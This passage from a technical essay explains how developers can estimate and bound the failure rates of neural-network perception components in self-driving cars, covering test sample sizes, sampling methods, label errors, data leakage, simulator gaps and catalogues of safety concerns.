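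Developers can also start with a target failure rate and calculate how many failures to permit in the test. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) does this for a component that recognises stop signs, and requires fewer than 149 misses in a test set of 100,000 images. All the images contain a stop sign, because the claim concerns only missed signs. At 95 per cent confidence, 148 misses would support an upper bound of 0.17 per cent on the miss rate per image. If several images show the same sign, however, the 100,000 images count as fewer than 100,000 independent tests.

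The number of failures observed determines the relative precision of an estimated failure rate. According to Kalra and Paddock's formula, developers need to observe $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ failures to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The lower the failure rate, the more encounters this takes. A component that fails in 1 per cent of encounters needs about 9,600 of them, and one with a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ needs about 9.6 million.

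The record should also state what kind of failure occurred and how many tests could have produced it. Salako and Muhammad use an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions by their monitor, with two needless interventions and two missed ones. The upper bound on the rate of all failures is 0.018 per cent. If only 500 of the cases called for an intervention, the monitor missed two of those 500, and the upper bound on its miss rate is 1.25 per cent, about 70 times the bound for all failures. Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the data conservatively.

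### Targets beyond the reach of testing

Safety engineers knew that very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing long before anyone proposed using neural networks to control a car's brakes. Two papers from 1993 set out the argument for aircraft software, where the usual limit for catastrophic failures is $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate directly takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of continuous operation.

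Littlewood and Strigini treated the question as one of Bayesian inference. As Strigini recalls in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, they found that the limited operation of an aircraft before certification "added almost nothing" to whatever confidence in $10^{-9}$ people had beforehand. The Beta distribution gives a feeling for why. If a system has run for $n$ trials without a failure and every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the probability that it will get through another $n$ trials is

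$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

A thousand successful flights would thus justify an even bet on the next thousand, and say very little about the next billion.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with classical statistics. They then examined whether the problem could be avoided by having several teams write separate versions of a program and having the system follow the majority. They found that, at these rates, experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently. The two-out-of-three vote between camera, lidar and radar has the same difficulty. Rushby, in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, applies the argument to machine learning and adds that even extensive prior experience does not guarantee the reliability that critical systems require.

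Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for cars in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that automated cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If deaths do occur, estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. If a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show an improvement under their significance test, and about 43 people would die over that distance.

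These distances depend on which event the developers count. The same rule gives about 4 million failure-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Showing a mean of 3.85 million kilometres between collisions requires about 11.5 million collision-free kilometres, three times the mean. Developers have no large fleet before release, but once one is in service they can measure such rates directly. Waymo, for example, reports 0.28 crashes with an airbag deployment per million miles, against 1.63 for its human benchmark.

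The target for perception alone is even stricter if we express it in deaths per kilometre. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) starts from one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres of human driving. It allows perception between a twentieth and a thousandth of that rate, because automated cars should be safer than human drivers and perception is only one source of risk. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this at 95 per cent confidence requires 15 billion to 750 billion kilometres without a fatal perception failure.

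### Testing the component and its surroundings separately

Developers rarely need to wait for deaths to measure a failure rate, because most perception errors do no harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses driving data from German highways to relate perception errors to vehicle failures. Other components or the traffic situation often mask an error, and the model accounts for this. For a mean of a million hours between vehicle failures, it requires a perception error rate below $10^{-5}$, and developers can test perception against that figure. Their claim about the vehicle then depends on how accurately the model represents masking.

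*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) divides the problem into the probability that perception fails when there is an obstacle, and the frequency of obstacles. Developers estimate an upper bound for each from separate data sets and multiply the two bounds. In an invented example, the car is allowed at most one collision with an obstacle caused by a perception failure per 10 million kilometres. Testing this directly takes 30 million kilometres without such a collision. Instead, the developers drive one million kilometres with any suitable sensor and count 80 obstacles, which supports an upper bound of one obstacle per 10,000 kilometres. They also test the perception system on 3,700 obstacles, and it misses none, which supports an upper bound of one miss per 1,000 obstacles. The product of these bounds is the required one collision per 10 million kilometres.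 Each bound has 97.5 per cent confidence, so the risk that at least one is wrong is at most 5 per cent.

The saving depends on where the 3,700 obstacles come from. If the developers wait to meet them on the road, at 80 per million kilometres, they must drive 46 million kilometres, more than in the direct test. They save effort only by staging the encounters on a test track, simulating them or collecting them from cars that are on the road anyway. Each of these choices requires an argument that the obstacles in the test are as hard to detect as those the car will meet.

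### Sampling where failures are likely

In a random sample, most encounters are easy and add little information. Stratified sampling reduces the waste. The developers divide the inputs into groups with known shares $w_s$ of the operational profile, measure the failure rate $\lambda_s$ in each group, and combine the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_s w_s \lambda_s$$

They can then run more tests in the difficult groups. The most efficient number of tests in a group is proportional to $w_s\sqrt{\lambda_s(1-\lambda_s)}$, the group's share multiplied by the standard deviation of a single result.

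The invented detector from the first section is a good candidate for sampling each group separately, since it misses 15 per cent of people with hidden legs and 0.05 per cent of the rest. A random sample of 10,000 encounters contains only about 100 people with hidden legs, while the efficient allocation includes about 1,400. This allocation gives the same precision as random sampling with a third as many tests. The developers can also recalculate the overall rate for another district without new tests, as long as the rates within the groups stay the same.

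A factor of three helps, but it is small compared with the gap between 300,000 and 300 million. Stratification also helps little when there are no observed failures to guide the sampling. If 99 per cent of encounters belong to a group in which the component has never failed, and the overall target is $10^{-5}$, the developers still need about 300,000 encounters from that group alone.

Importance sampling can save much more. Here the developers replace the operational profile $P$ with another distribution $Q$ that produces dangerous inputs more often, usually in a simulator. They correct for this by weighting every failure with the ratio of the two probabilities:

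$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F(i_j)\,\frac{P(i_j)}{Q(i_j)}$$

$F(i_j)$ is 1 if the component fails on input $i_j$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if $Q$ can produce every input on which the component might fail in operation.

For example, suppose that low sun behind a pedestrian occurs in one encounter in 10,000 and makes the detector fail in 10 per cent of those encounters. These failures contribute $10^{-5}$ to the failure rate. With random sampling, the developers would need the 9.6 million encounters calculated above to measure this contribution to within 20 per cent. If the simulator instead produces low sun in half of all runs, each of these failures gets a weight of $10^{-4}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-4}$, and about 1,800 runs achieve the same precision, a reduction by a factor of about 5,000.

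Suppose the detector has a second weakness, unknown to anyone and unrelated to the sun, which also causes failures at a rate of $10^{-5}$. Only 900 of the 1,800 runs take place without low sun, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the second weakness does not show up. The developers would then report half the true rate with a narrow confidence interval around it. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a single failure with a weight of about 2 would push the estimate above $10^{-3}$. Importance sampling is therefore a poor way to rule out unknown weaknesses, even though it measures known ones precisely.

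Developers can choose $Q$ automatically with the cross-entropy method. They run a batch of simulations, select the runs that came closest to failure, fit a new distribution to them and repeat. The method finds only weaknesses that the search can reach from the starting distribution. Salako and Muhammad note that such accelerated approaches typically require fully specified prior distributions, detailed data that distinguish types of failure, or validated simulation models. A simulation model is hard to validate for a camera component, because the component may fail on rendered images for different reasons than on real ones.

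Another technique, multilevel splitting, divides the path to a rare failure into stages. Before a collision with a pedestrian, for example, the gap might have to shrink below ten metres, then below five, and so on. The simulator copies the runs that reach a stage and continues each copy with different random events. If there are five stages and one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, the probability of a collision is $0.1^5 = 10^{-5}$. With 1,000 runs per stage, 5,000 in total, the standard error is about 21 per cent of the result, whereas ordinary simulation would need some 2.2 million runs to match it. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but copies of the same run are not, so the real reduction in runs is smaller. The technique also requires a quantity that shows how close a run is to failure. For a whole car, this can be the distance to a pedestrian, but a classifier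 that judges single images may have no comparable quantity.

### Extrapolating from near-misses

Extreme value theory uses a similar idea on data that the developers already have. Engineers use it to estimate, for example, the height of a flood that occurs once in a thousand years from a much shorter record. For a detector, the developers could record the delay between the moment when a pedestrian becomes visible and the moment when the detector reports the person. Delays above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution under fairly broad conditions. The probability that a delay exceeds the limit $L$ is then

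$$\Pr(\text{delay} > L) \approx \zeta_u \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{L-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\zeta_u$ is the share of delays above the threshold, $\sigma$ describes their spread, and $\xi$ determines how quickly very long delays become rare. When $\xi$ is zero, the bracketed expression and its exponent become $e^{-(L-u)/\sigma}$.

In a hypothetical test of 10,000 encounters, 100 delays exceed half a second and none exceeds the limit of 1.5 seconds. The zero-failure rule supports only an upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ on the failure rate. If the developers fit the distribution and obtain $\sigma = 0.145$ seconds and $\xi = 0$, the estimated failure rate is $10^{-5}$, thirty times lower than that bound.

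However, the estimate is very sensitive to $\xi$, which has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 long delays. If the true value of $\xi$ is 0.2 and $\sigma$ stays the same, the failure rate is $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$. If it is $-0.2$, a delay of 1.5 seconds is impossible. These cases can hardly be distinguished from the data, so an upper bound that accounts for the uncertainty in $\xi$ is much closer to the result of the zero-failure rule than one would expect from the estimate.

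The method also assumes that failures are more extreme versions of near-misses. That is plausible for a detector that takes longer to find people in the dark. But if a detector never recognises someone in an animal costume, neither its delays for other people nor the fitted distribution will show the problem.

### How low direct measurement can go

For target failure rates from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$, developers need between 300 and 30,000 failure-free tests, which most projects can run. Zhao and colleagues also consider it feasible to collect evidence for per-mile failure rates in this range, and give the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs.

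A target of $10^{-5}$ per encounter is feasible to test if encounters are frequent. A hundred cars that each meet ten pedestrians an hour in critical situations can record 300,000 encounters if each drives for 300 hours. For a target of $10^{-6}$, each car would have to drive for 3,000 hours, which is conceivable for a large manufacturer. At this scale, the labels and the choice of routes are likely to limit the argument more than the number of encounters does.

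When an encounter is rare, the driving time needed to collect a large enough sample becomes the limit. A partly blocked lane occurs once every 50 hours of driving, and showing that the component meets the tolerable failure rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ requires 6 million failure-free encounters. Collecting them on the road would take 300 million hours, so developers have to stage or simulate the encounters.

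Redundancy is of limited help. With the radar as a backup, the camera in the earlier example needs to reach a failure rate of only $10^{-5}$, which is measurable. But to show directly that the radar catches 99.9 per cent of camera failures, the developers would need to observe about 3,000 such failures, and the radar would have to catch them all. Collecting that many would take 300 million encounters, as many as testing the complete system directly against $10^{-8}$.

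## Checking whether the measured rate can be trusted

The 200 failures in 40,000 encounters gave an upper bound of 0.56 per cent. That bound holds only if the developers sampled the encounters as they occur in operation, the encounters were independent, the labels were correct, the test data did not influence development, and any simulator or test track gave the same results as the road. Allowing for chance adds only 0.06 percentage points to the measured rate of 0.5 per cent. If one of these assumptions is false, the measured rate can be too low by about ten times that amount, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

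### A sample that differs from operation

Developers cannot draw test encounters at random from future traffic because they have no complete list of it. They send cars out on test routes instead, and the choice of routes, seasons and hours favours some inputs over others. ISO 21448 requires test data that approximate the real world, but Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, find no practical guidance in the standard on how to collect such data. Conventional software has the same problem. According to *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013), it is difficult, if not impossible, to know the exact operational profile before release, and experience with similar products gives only a rough estimate.

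Burton estimates the failure rate as the share of failures in the sample. This assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which may not be true, as Burton and Herd note. The assumption does no harm if the sample is drawn at random from operation, because common inputs then appear more often and carry more weight. But it can distort the estimate when developers have chosen the inputs to cover many conditions. Suppose that the 40,000 encounters are split equally between four conditions, with 10 failures in daylight, 50 in darkness, 40 in rain and 100 in snow. The share of failures is 0.5 per cent. In a region where 70 per cent of encounters happen in daylight, 20 per cent in darkness, 9 per cent in rain and 1 per cent in snow, the failure rate is 0.22 per cent. Where those shares are 20, 30, 10 and 40 per cent, it is 0.61 per cent.

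Developers can bound this error if they know roughly how far the sample and operation differ. If no kind of encounter is more than $r$ times as common in operation as in the sample, the failure rate in operation is at most $r$ times the rate in the sample. Snow is 1.6 times as common in the second region as in the sample, and no other condition exceeds that ratio, so the failure rate there is at most 0.8 per cent, however the failures are distributed across conditions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) cites a conservative confidence bound that Bishop and Povyakalo derived for systems whose test and operational profiles differ.

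No such ratio exists for inputs that are missing from the sample altogether. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of operation, the failure rate is

$$\lambda = (1-\varepsilon)\,\lambda_{\text{sampled}} + \varepsilon\,\lambda_{\text{new}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 per cent and the component fails on every new input, the failure rate is $0.995 \times 0.5 + 0.5$, or almost 1 per cent. That is about twice the measured 0.5 per cent, and the upper bound rises from 0.56 to 1.06 per cent.

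Developers can roughly estimate $\varepsilon$ with the Good–Turing method. They sort the encounters into kinds, for instance by weather, light, road layout and type of road user, and count the kinds that occur exactly once. Dividing that count by the total number of encounters gives an estimate of the share of operation that belongs to kinds they have never seen. If 200 of the 40,000 encounters are the only one of their kind, the share is about 0.5 per cent. The estimate depends on how finely the developers divide the kinds, and it also needs a random sample. If a fleet drove only in summer, it recorded no snowy encounters, so the estimate cannot show that they are missing. Developers therefore also have to compare their sample with outside records, such as weather data and accident reports. If they find that some conditions are missing, they can collect data on them or exclude them from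 the conditions in which the component may operate.

### The heavy tail

Some conditions are so rare that even a very long test misses most of them. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once in a million miles. Each drives a billion test miles. The first car has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Each kind appears about ten times in the test, and with luck the developers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Only 1 per cent of these appear in the test. After the developers fix them, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles, because the remaining kinds, though individually negligible, together account for almost all the risk.

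Both test logs contain about 1,000 surprises, so the developers can't tell from the count which car they have, but they can tell from how often each kind of surprise recurs. In the first log nearly every kind recurs, and in the second almost every surprise is the only one of its kind. The Good–Turing estimate for the second log is about one surprise of a kind not yet seen per million miles, which is correct.

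Direct measurement can still give the right rate despite the heavy tail, as long as the test miles resemble operation. For both cars, that rate is one surprise per million miles. Developers should not subtract the failures they have fixed. A team that corrects the causes of its 200 failures has to test on a new sample to support a claim that the rate is now near zero. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety.

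It is still uncertain how heavy the tail is. Koopman chose the numbers for illustration, and the statement on the slide that the real world has a heavy-tailed distribution ends in a question mark. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that a power law, under which extreme values become rare only slowly, fits risky driving behaviour in data from several continents. This is evidence that extreme driving behaviour has a heavy tail, but it is little evidence of how many kinds of strange object a camera will encounter.

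Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a better reason to expect a long tail in perception, which is that ordinary things can form new combinations. Any training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects, so a long tail is plausible, though we can't tell from this argument how long it is.

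### Images from the same clip

Suppose now that the 40,000 tests were images and not separate encounters, and that they came from 400 video clips of 100 images each. As with the images of Pai's "No Entry" sign, the results within a clip are not independent. If the correlation between two images of a clip is $\rho = 0.3$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{40000}{1+99\times 0.3} \approx 1300$$

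where $m$ is the number of images per clip. The measured rate is still 0.5 per cent, but it now carries the weight of about 6.5 failures in 1,300 independent tests. The usual normal approximation puts the upper bound at roughly 0.8 per cent. That approximation is too optimistic for so few failures, and the exact binomial method gives about 0.96 per cent.

Developers can see the dependence by counting failures per clip. Independent failures would fall in about 160 of the 400 clips, and a clip with five would be very unusual. A correlation of 0.3 could mean that six or seven clips contain about 30 failures each. The remedy is to record more clips rather than more images. With 4,000 clips of ten images and the same correlation, the effective sample grows to almost 11,000 and the exact bound falls to 0.63 per cent. Clips from one drive also share the weather and the dirt on the lens, so developers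 may need to treat the whole drive as one unit.

This diagnosis requires failures, because a record of 300,000 encounters without any contains no information about how failures would cluster. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, accepts independence as reasonable when demands on the software are rare and the system and its surroundings effectively reset between them. Encounters with two pedestrians on different days may meet these conditions. But Salako warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and then calculate with the least favourable assumptions those beliefs allow. The related paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability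 using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the damage from wrongly assuming independence depends on how reliable the software is, the order of successes and failures in the test, and the kind of dependence.

### Wrong labels

The developers recheck 1,000 randomly chosen labels and find 3 wrong. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of wrong labels is then about 0.77 per cent, higher than the measured failure rate. If every wrong label hid a failure, the failure rate could be as high as $0.56 + 0.77 = 1.33$ per cent. Wrong labels can also make the measured rate too high. If a poster of a person is labelled as a person, a detector that correctly ignores it appears to fail. At the upper bound, about 310 encounters would have wrong labels, enough to account for all 200 recorded failures.

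A wrong label hides a failure only if the detector makes the same mistake as the person who labelled the image. If the two made their mistakes independently, this would happen in a negligible 0.004 per cent or so of encounters. But both have trouble with people who are small, distant or half hidden. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in part of KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes. Among people at least 25 pixels tall, they found 330 whom the original labels had overlooked or marked with a badly placed box. One detector found 260 of these people, while another found only 186 and so missed 44 per cent. If that 44 per cent applied to the record of 40,000, wrong labels could hide failures in 0.34 per cent of encounters, which is less than half the worst case but still two-thirds of the measured rate.

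Public benchmarks have label error rates far above 0.77 per cent. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from four benchmarks and found that the original labels missed from 11 per cent of visible objects in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, to 42 per cent in KITTI. The KITTI figure includes regions that its makers had deliberately left unlabelled. A stricter count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on. By that count, the missing objects still amount to 2.4 per cent of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6 per cent in Cityscapes.

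The new labels changed the scores considerably. One detector's average precision fell from 75 to 27 per cent on KITTI and rose from 38 to 44 per cent on Cityscapes, but the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same. A benchmark with faulty labels can therefore be useless for estimating a failure rate even if it helps developers choose between detectors.

Automatic searches for label errors are of limited help because they usually start from the predictions of a detector, which may have missed the same objects. In the 2026 study, the best method found between 44 and 62 per cent of the errors, depending on the data set. Simple relabelling can even make the labels worse. When annotators in the 2025 study were asked only whether each box showed a pedestrian, their answers introduced several hundred new errors. The study's most careful procedure took nearly four minutes of annotators' time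 per box, or about 2,500 hours for 40,000 boxes. It may still have missed about 0.5 per cent of pedestrians, which is as much as the entire failure rate in the example.

Instead of relabelling everything, the developers can review all 200 recorded failures to remove the false ones and carefully recheck a random sample of the passes. If 6,000 rechecked passes contain no hidden failure, the upper bound on the rate of hidden failures is 0.05 per cent. The reviewers should not see the detector's output, because it could lead them to repeat its mistakes.

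### Test data that influenced the component

A test set loses its value when developers use it to make decisions. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per cent and a version whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developers test 20 such versions and release one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. This chance is lower if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. The developers can correct for the selection by dividing the permitted 5 per cent risk by 20. For 200 failures, this raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.56 to about 0.61 per cent.

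The correction only covers choosing between finished versions. It doesn't help if the developers look at the 200 failures and add similar images to the training data, because the component can then learn to pass this test while its failure rate in operation hardly changes. For example, *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes a lidar detector for two roadside sites whose developers could use real data only for statistics and validation. The settings they fitted to the few objects in a small validation set lost their advantage on the test set.

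Test data can also leak into training without anyone looking at the results. KITTI's images come from continuous recordings, so if developers split them at random, the same street corner or person can appear in both the training and test sets. *Paved2Paradise* (2023) points out that a pedestrian detector trained on KITTI could in effect "peek" at people in the test set. Developers should therefore assign each drive or place entirely to training or entirely to testing. A separate team can hold the final test set and release only the result. After a failed test, the next version needs a new test set. A clearly higher failure rate on new data from the same operational profile is the usual sign that the old set had influenced development.

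### Simulators and test tracks

A simulator can miss failures that would occur on the road and produce failures that would not. Both happened when Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in simulation. On the harder track, a lidar-based driving system failed in 4 of 8 real runs and in none of 8 simulated ones. A camera-based system failed in all 5 simulated runs on that track and in none of the 5 real ones. In a different room, the camera-based system failed in all 3 real runs and in none of the simulated ones.

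When given the true positions of the obstacles, the lidar system completed all 8 runs in both settings, so the difference came from perception and not from the way the car moved. With so few runs, all four failures would fall on the real side about once in 26 such experiments even if the real and simulated cars were equally likely to fail. The percentages also can't be transferred from a toy car to a road vehicle. But the experiment shows that a simulator can be wrong in either direction on the same track, so no general safety margin can correct for the error.

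Developers can look for such differences by running the same encounters in the simulator and on the road and comparing each pair of verdicts. A low target requires many pairs. If 300 pairs contain no case in which the simulated component passes and the real one fails, the upper bound on the rate of such cases is 1 per cent, twice the measured failure rate in the example. Reducing the bound to $10^{-5}$ would take 300,000 real encounters, as many as the road test that the simulator was supposed to replace.

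Making a simulator more realistic also does not by itself show that simulated and real tests give the same verdict, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They reviewed 235 studies that measure the gap between simulation and reality or try to reduce it. Of these, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but only 61 studies reported more than one type of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics or safety outcomes).

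The same applies to artificial rain on a test track. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that, for a perception test to be credible, developers should check whether the drops resemble natural rain and whether detection deteriorates as it does in natural rain, as well as checking the rain's nominal intensity.

Some differences between simulated and real data are easy to find. The digital copies of the two sites in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* contained no walking pedestrians, and each simulated frame had about 220,000 lidar points, compared with 50,000 in the test data. The copies were used for training, but a test on them could not have revealed any missed walkers. *DrivIng* (2026) makes this kind of check easier by providing recordings from a real route together with a digital copy that includes over 10,000 traffic signs. Developers can replay the recorded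 traffic at its original coordinates and compare the simulated and real sensor data for the same moment, although generic models stand in for the actual vehicles.

Another remedy is to simulate less. In the model-car experiment, the researchers also inserted virtual obstacles into the real car's live sensor data. The lidar system then failed in 4 of 8 runs, as it had in reality, and the collisions occurred at the same place. This approach keeps the real sensor's noise and lighting, but the obstacles are still artificial.

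### Whether worst-case additions are too harsh

Adding the worst cases for dependence, missing conditions and wrong labels gives about $0.96 + 0.5 + 0.77 = 2.2$ per cent, more than four times the measured rate. This is too high as an estimate because it assumes that the detector misses everyone in unfamiliar conditions and everyone missing from the labels, and that chance was unfavourable in both the test and the label check. A detector that works in rain and darkness will probably find some people in fog. If it fails in one in ten encounters in unfamiliar conditions, the addition for missing conditions falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percentage points.

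The sum is still useful as a first check. If the limit is 3 per cent, the component passes even in the worst case, and the developers don't have to settle how well it performs in fog. If the limit is 0.6 per cent, any one of the three problems can push the failure rate over it, so the developers have to record more clips, recheck labels and look for missing conditions. They could instead discount the result according to how far they trust each premise, as in subjective logic, but they would still have to justify the size of the discount.

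The milder assumption about unfamiliar conditions also needs evidence. To support a failure rate of at most one in ten there, the developers need 29 representative encounters without a failure. If the target is $10^{-5}$ and 0.5 per cent of operation is unlike the sample, the component may fail in at most one in 500 encounters in those unfamiliar conditions, even if it never fails anywhere else. Showing this takes about 1,500 failure-free tests in conditions that the developers have not yet identified.

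## Finding and measuring the insufficiencies

The developers whose detector failed in 200 of 40,000 encounters know how often it fails on their sample, but not why. If they knew the causes, they could look for other encounters where the detector would fail for the same reasons, including some not in the sample. Burton proposes a safety analysis for this, similar to the failure modes and effects analysis that engineers have long used for conventional systems.

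The developers start by listing the classes of error that could break the safety contract, such as missed or phantom pedestrians. They trace each class to an insufficiency in the model, and the insufficiency to its cause. For each cause they choose a design-time measure, a metric that shows whether the measure worked, and a validation target for that metric. If too many errors remain, they add an operation-time measure and determine its diagnostic coverage. They can also start from a failure in testing and work back to its cause, which may reveal a weakness that nobody had listed.

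Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, slightly simplified, looks like this:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Metric | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Coverage of operating conditions | None |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated network outputs | Temperature scaling | Remaining error and accuracy rates | None |
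| Missed pedestrian | Brittleness | Sensitivity to small input changes | Adversarial training | Robustness to attacks and disturbances | Robustness certificates |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification | Balanced training set | Coverage of operating conditions | Comparison with other sensors |
| Phantom pedestrian | Reliance on spurious cues | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Separation of concepts inside the network | Plausibility checks |
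| Phantom pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Change in the inputs over time | None | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

Poor generalisation is one insufficiency that can cause a detector to miss pedestrians. For example, if nobody specified that wheelchair users count as pedestrians, the training set might contain few of them and the detector might often miss them. The developers could add images of wheelchair users and check that the training set now covers them. This check measures the data, not the detector, which might still miss wheelchair users after training on a thousand examples. The developers therefore also need to measure the detector's recall on wheelchair users.

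To reduce brittleness, the developers train the detector on images that a program has altered to provoke errors, then measure how large an alteration it tolerates. The last row has no design-time measure. For example, if a shop chain puts up life-size cardboard figures after the car goes on sale, the training images could not have included them, and only a check during operation can stop the detector from reporting them as people.

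Developers can derive a validation target from the acceptance criterion. The detector from the first section misses 15 per cent of people with hidden legs and 0.05 per cent of everyone else. In the district where people with hidden legs make up 10 per cent of encounters, everyone else contributes 0.045 percentage points to the failure rate. The limit is 0.5 per cent, which leaves 0.455 points for people with hidden legs. The detector may therefore miss at most 4.55 per cent of them, so the validation target is a recall of about 95.5 per cent. If a radar caught half of these misses, a recall of 90.9 per cent would be enough.

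### Catalogues of insufficiencies

Published catalogues give developers a longer list of weaknesses to start from. Four engineers at the car supplier Bosch describe nine "safety concerns" in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), and argue for each from the research literature and from how neural networks learn. Six concern the model and the world it works in: unrepresentative data, change over time, incomprehensible behaviour, unknown behaviour in rare critical situations, unreliable confidence values and brittleness. The other three make the measured failure rate less trustworthy: leaks between training and test data, poor labels, and metrics that don't account for safety.

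Two of the four engineers later helped revise the list. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) discussed it with other safety experts and expanded it to fourteen concerns in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They grouped the concerns by origin (the open world, the data, the network and its evaluation) so that a company can assign each one to the right team.

*AI Hazard Management*, by Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), has a longer list of 24 "AI hazards", ranging from overfitting to missing documentation. They collected the hazards from literature on several industries and disciplines, then consolidated the list around one application, a network that detects ground faults in a power grid.

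*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) turns such lists into a procedure. A team selects the concerns that apply to its system, breaks each one down into goals, and writes requirements that are either met or not met. It then applies metrics and countermeasures until the component meets every requirement. The paper's example is a network that marks the track in camera images for a driverless regional train. "Lack of robustness" becomes a separate requirement for each condition, including sensor noise, bad light, bad weather, dirt on the lens and partial occlusion, so good results in one condition can't make up for bad results in another.

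The train example contains no measurements, and its thresholds are placeholders for a team of experts to fill in. The example shows how to organise the evidence but not whether a real track detector would pass. A component that reaches a threshold still has the weakness, though within limits, so Schnitzer and colleagues go too far when they describe the aim as demonstrating the "absence" of safety concerns.

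The catalogues make it harder to forget a known kind of weakness. They are less useful as evidence that a list is complete, because they agree partly as a result of later ones building on earlier ones. They also don't measure how many failures each weakness causes.

### Gaps in coverage

To find which conditions their data lack, the developers describe each encounter with a few variables. Suppose they use weather (4 values), day or night (2), kind of pedestrian (5), degree of occlusion (3), clean or dirty lens (2), parked cars or none (2), and one person or a group (2). Coverage is the share of possible values that occur in the data. *WM-Cov* (2026) applies this measure to simulated driving and also calculates it for pairs of values, such as a child in fog.

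The seven variables have $4\cdot 2\cdot 5\cdot 3\cdot 2\cdot 2\cdot 2 = 960$ full combinations. The number of pairs is much smaller. The variables have 20 values in total, and the squares of the seven numbers add up to 66, so there are

$$\frac{20^2-66}{2} = 167$$

pairs of values from two different variables. A single encounter contains 21 of these pairs. The developers need at least 20 encounters, because weather and kind of pedestrian alone form 20 pairs, and 20 well-chosen encounters do cover all 167. Such a set is called a covering array. In practice, the developers first have to remove impossible combinations. In a small example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 2 of 36 combinations are impossible, and 9 of the other 34 cover all the pairs that can occur.

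*TestifAI* (2026) explains that testers who use covering arrays assume that most failures depend on only a few variables at once. The seven variables also form 756 triples of values. Of these, 60 combine weather, kind of pedestrian and occlusion, and 20 encounters can contain at most 20 of those 60. If the detector misses only half-hidden children in fog, a covering array for pairs will probably not include such a child. Even for pairs, full coverage is weak evidence of good performance, because a detector with a very high failure rate for children in fog could still detect one.

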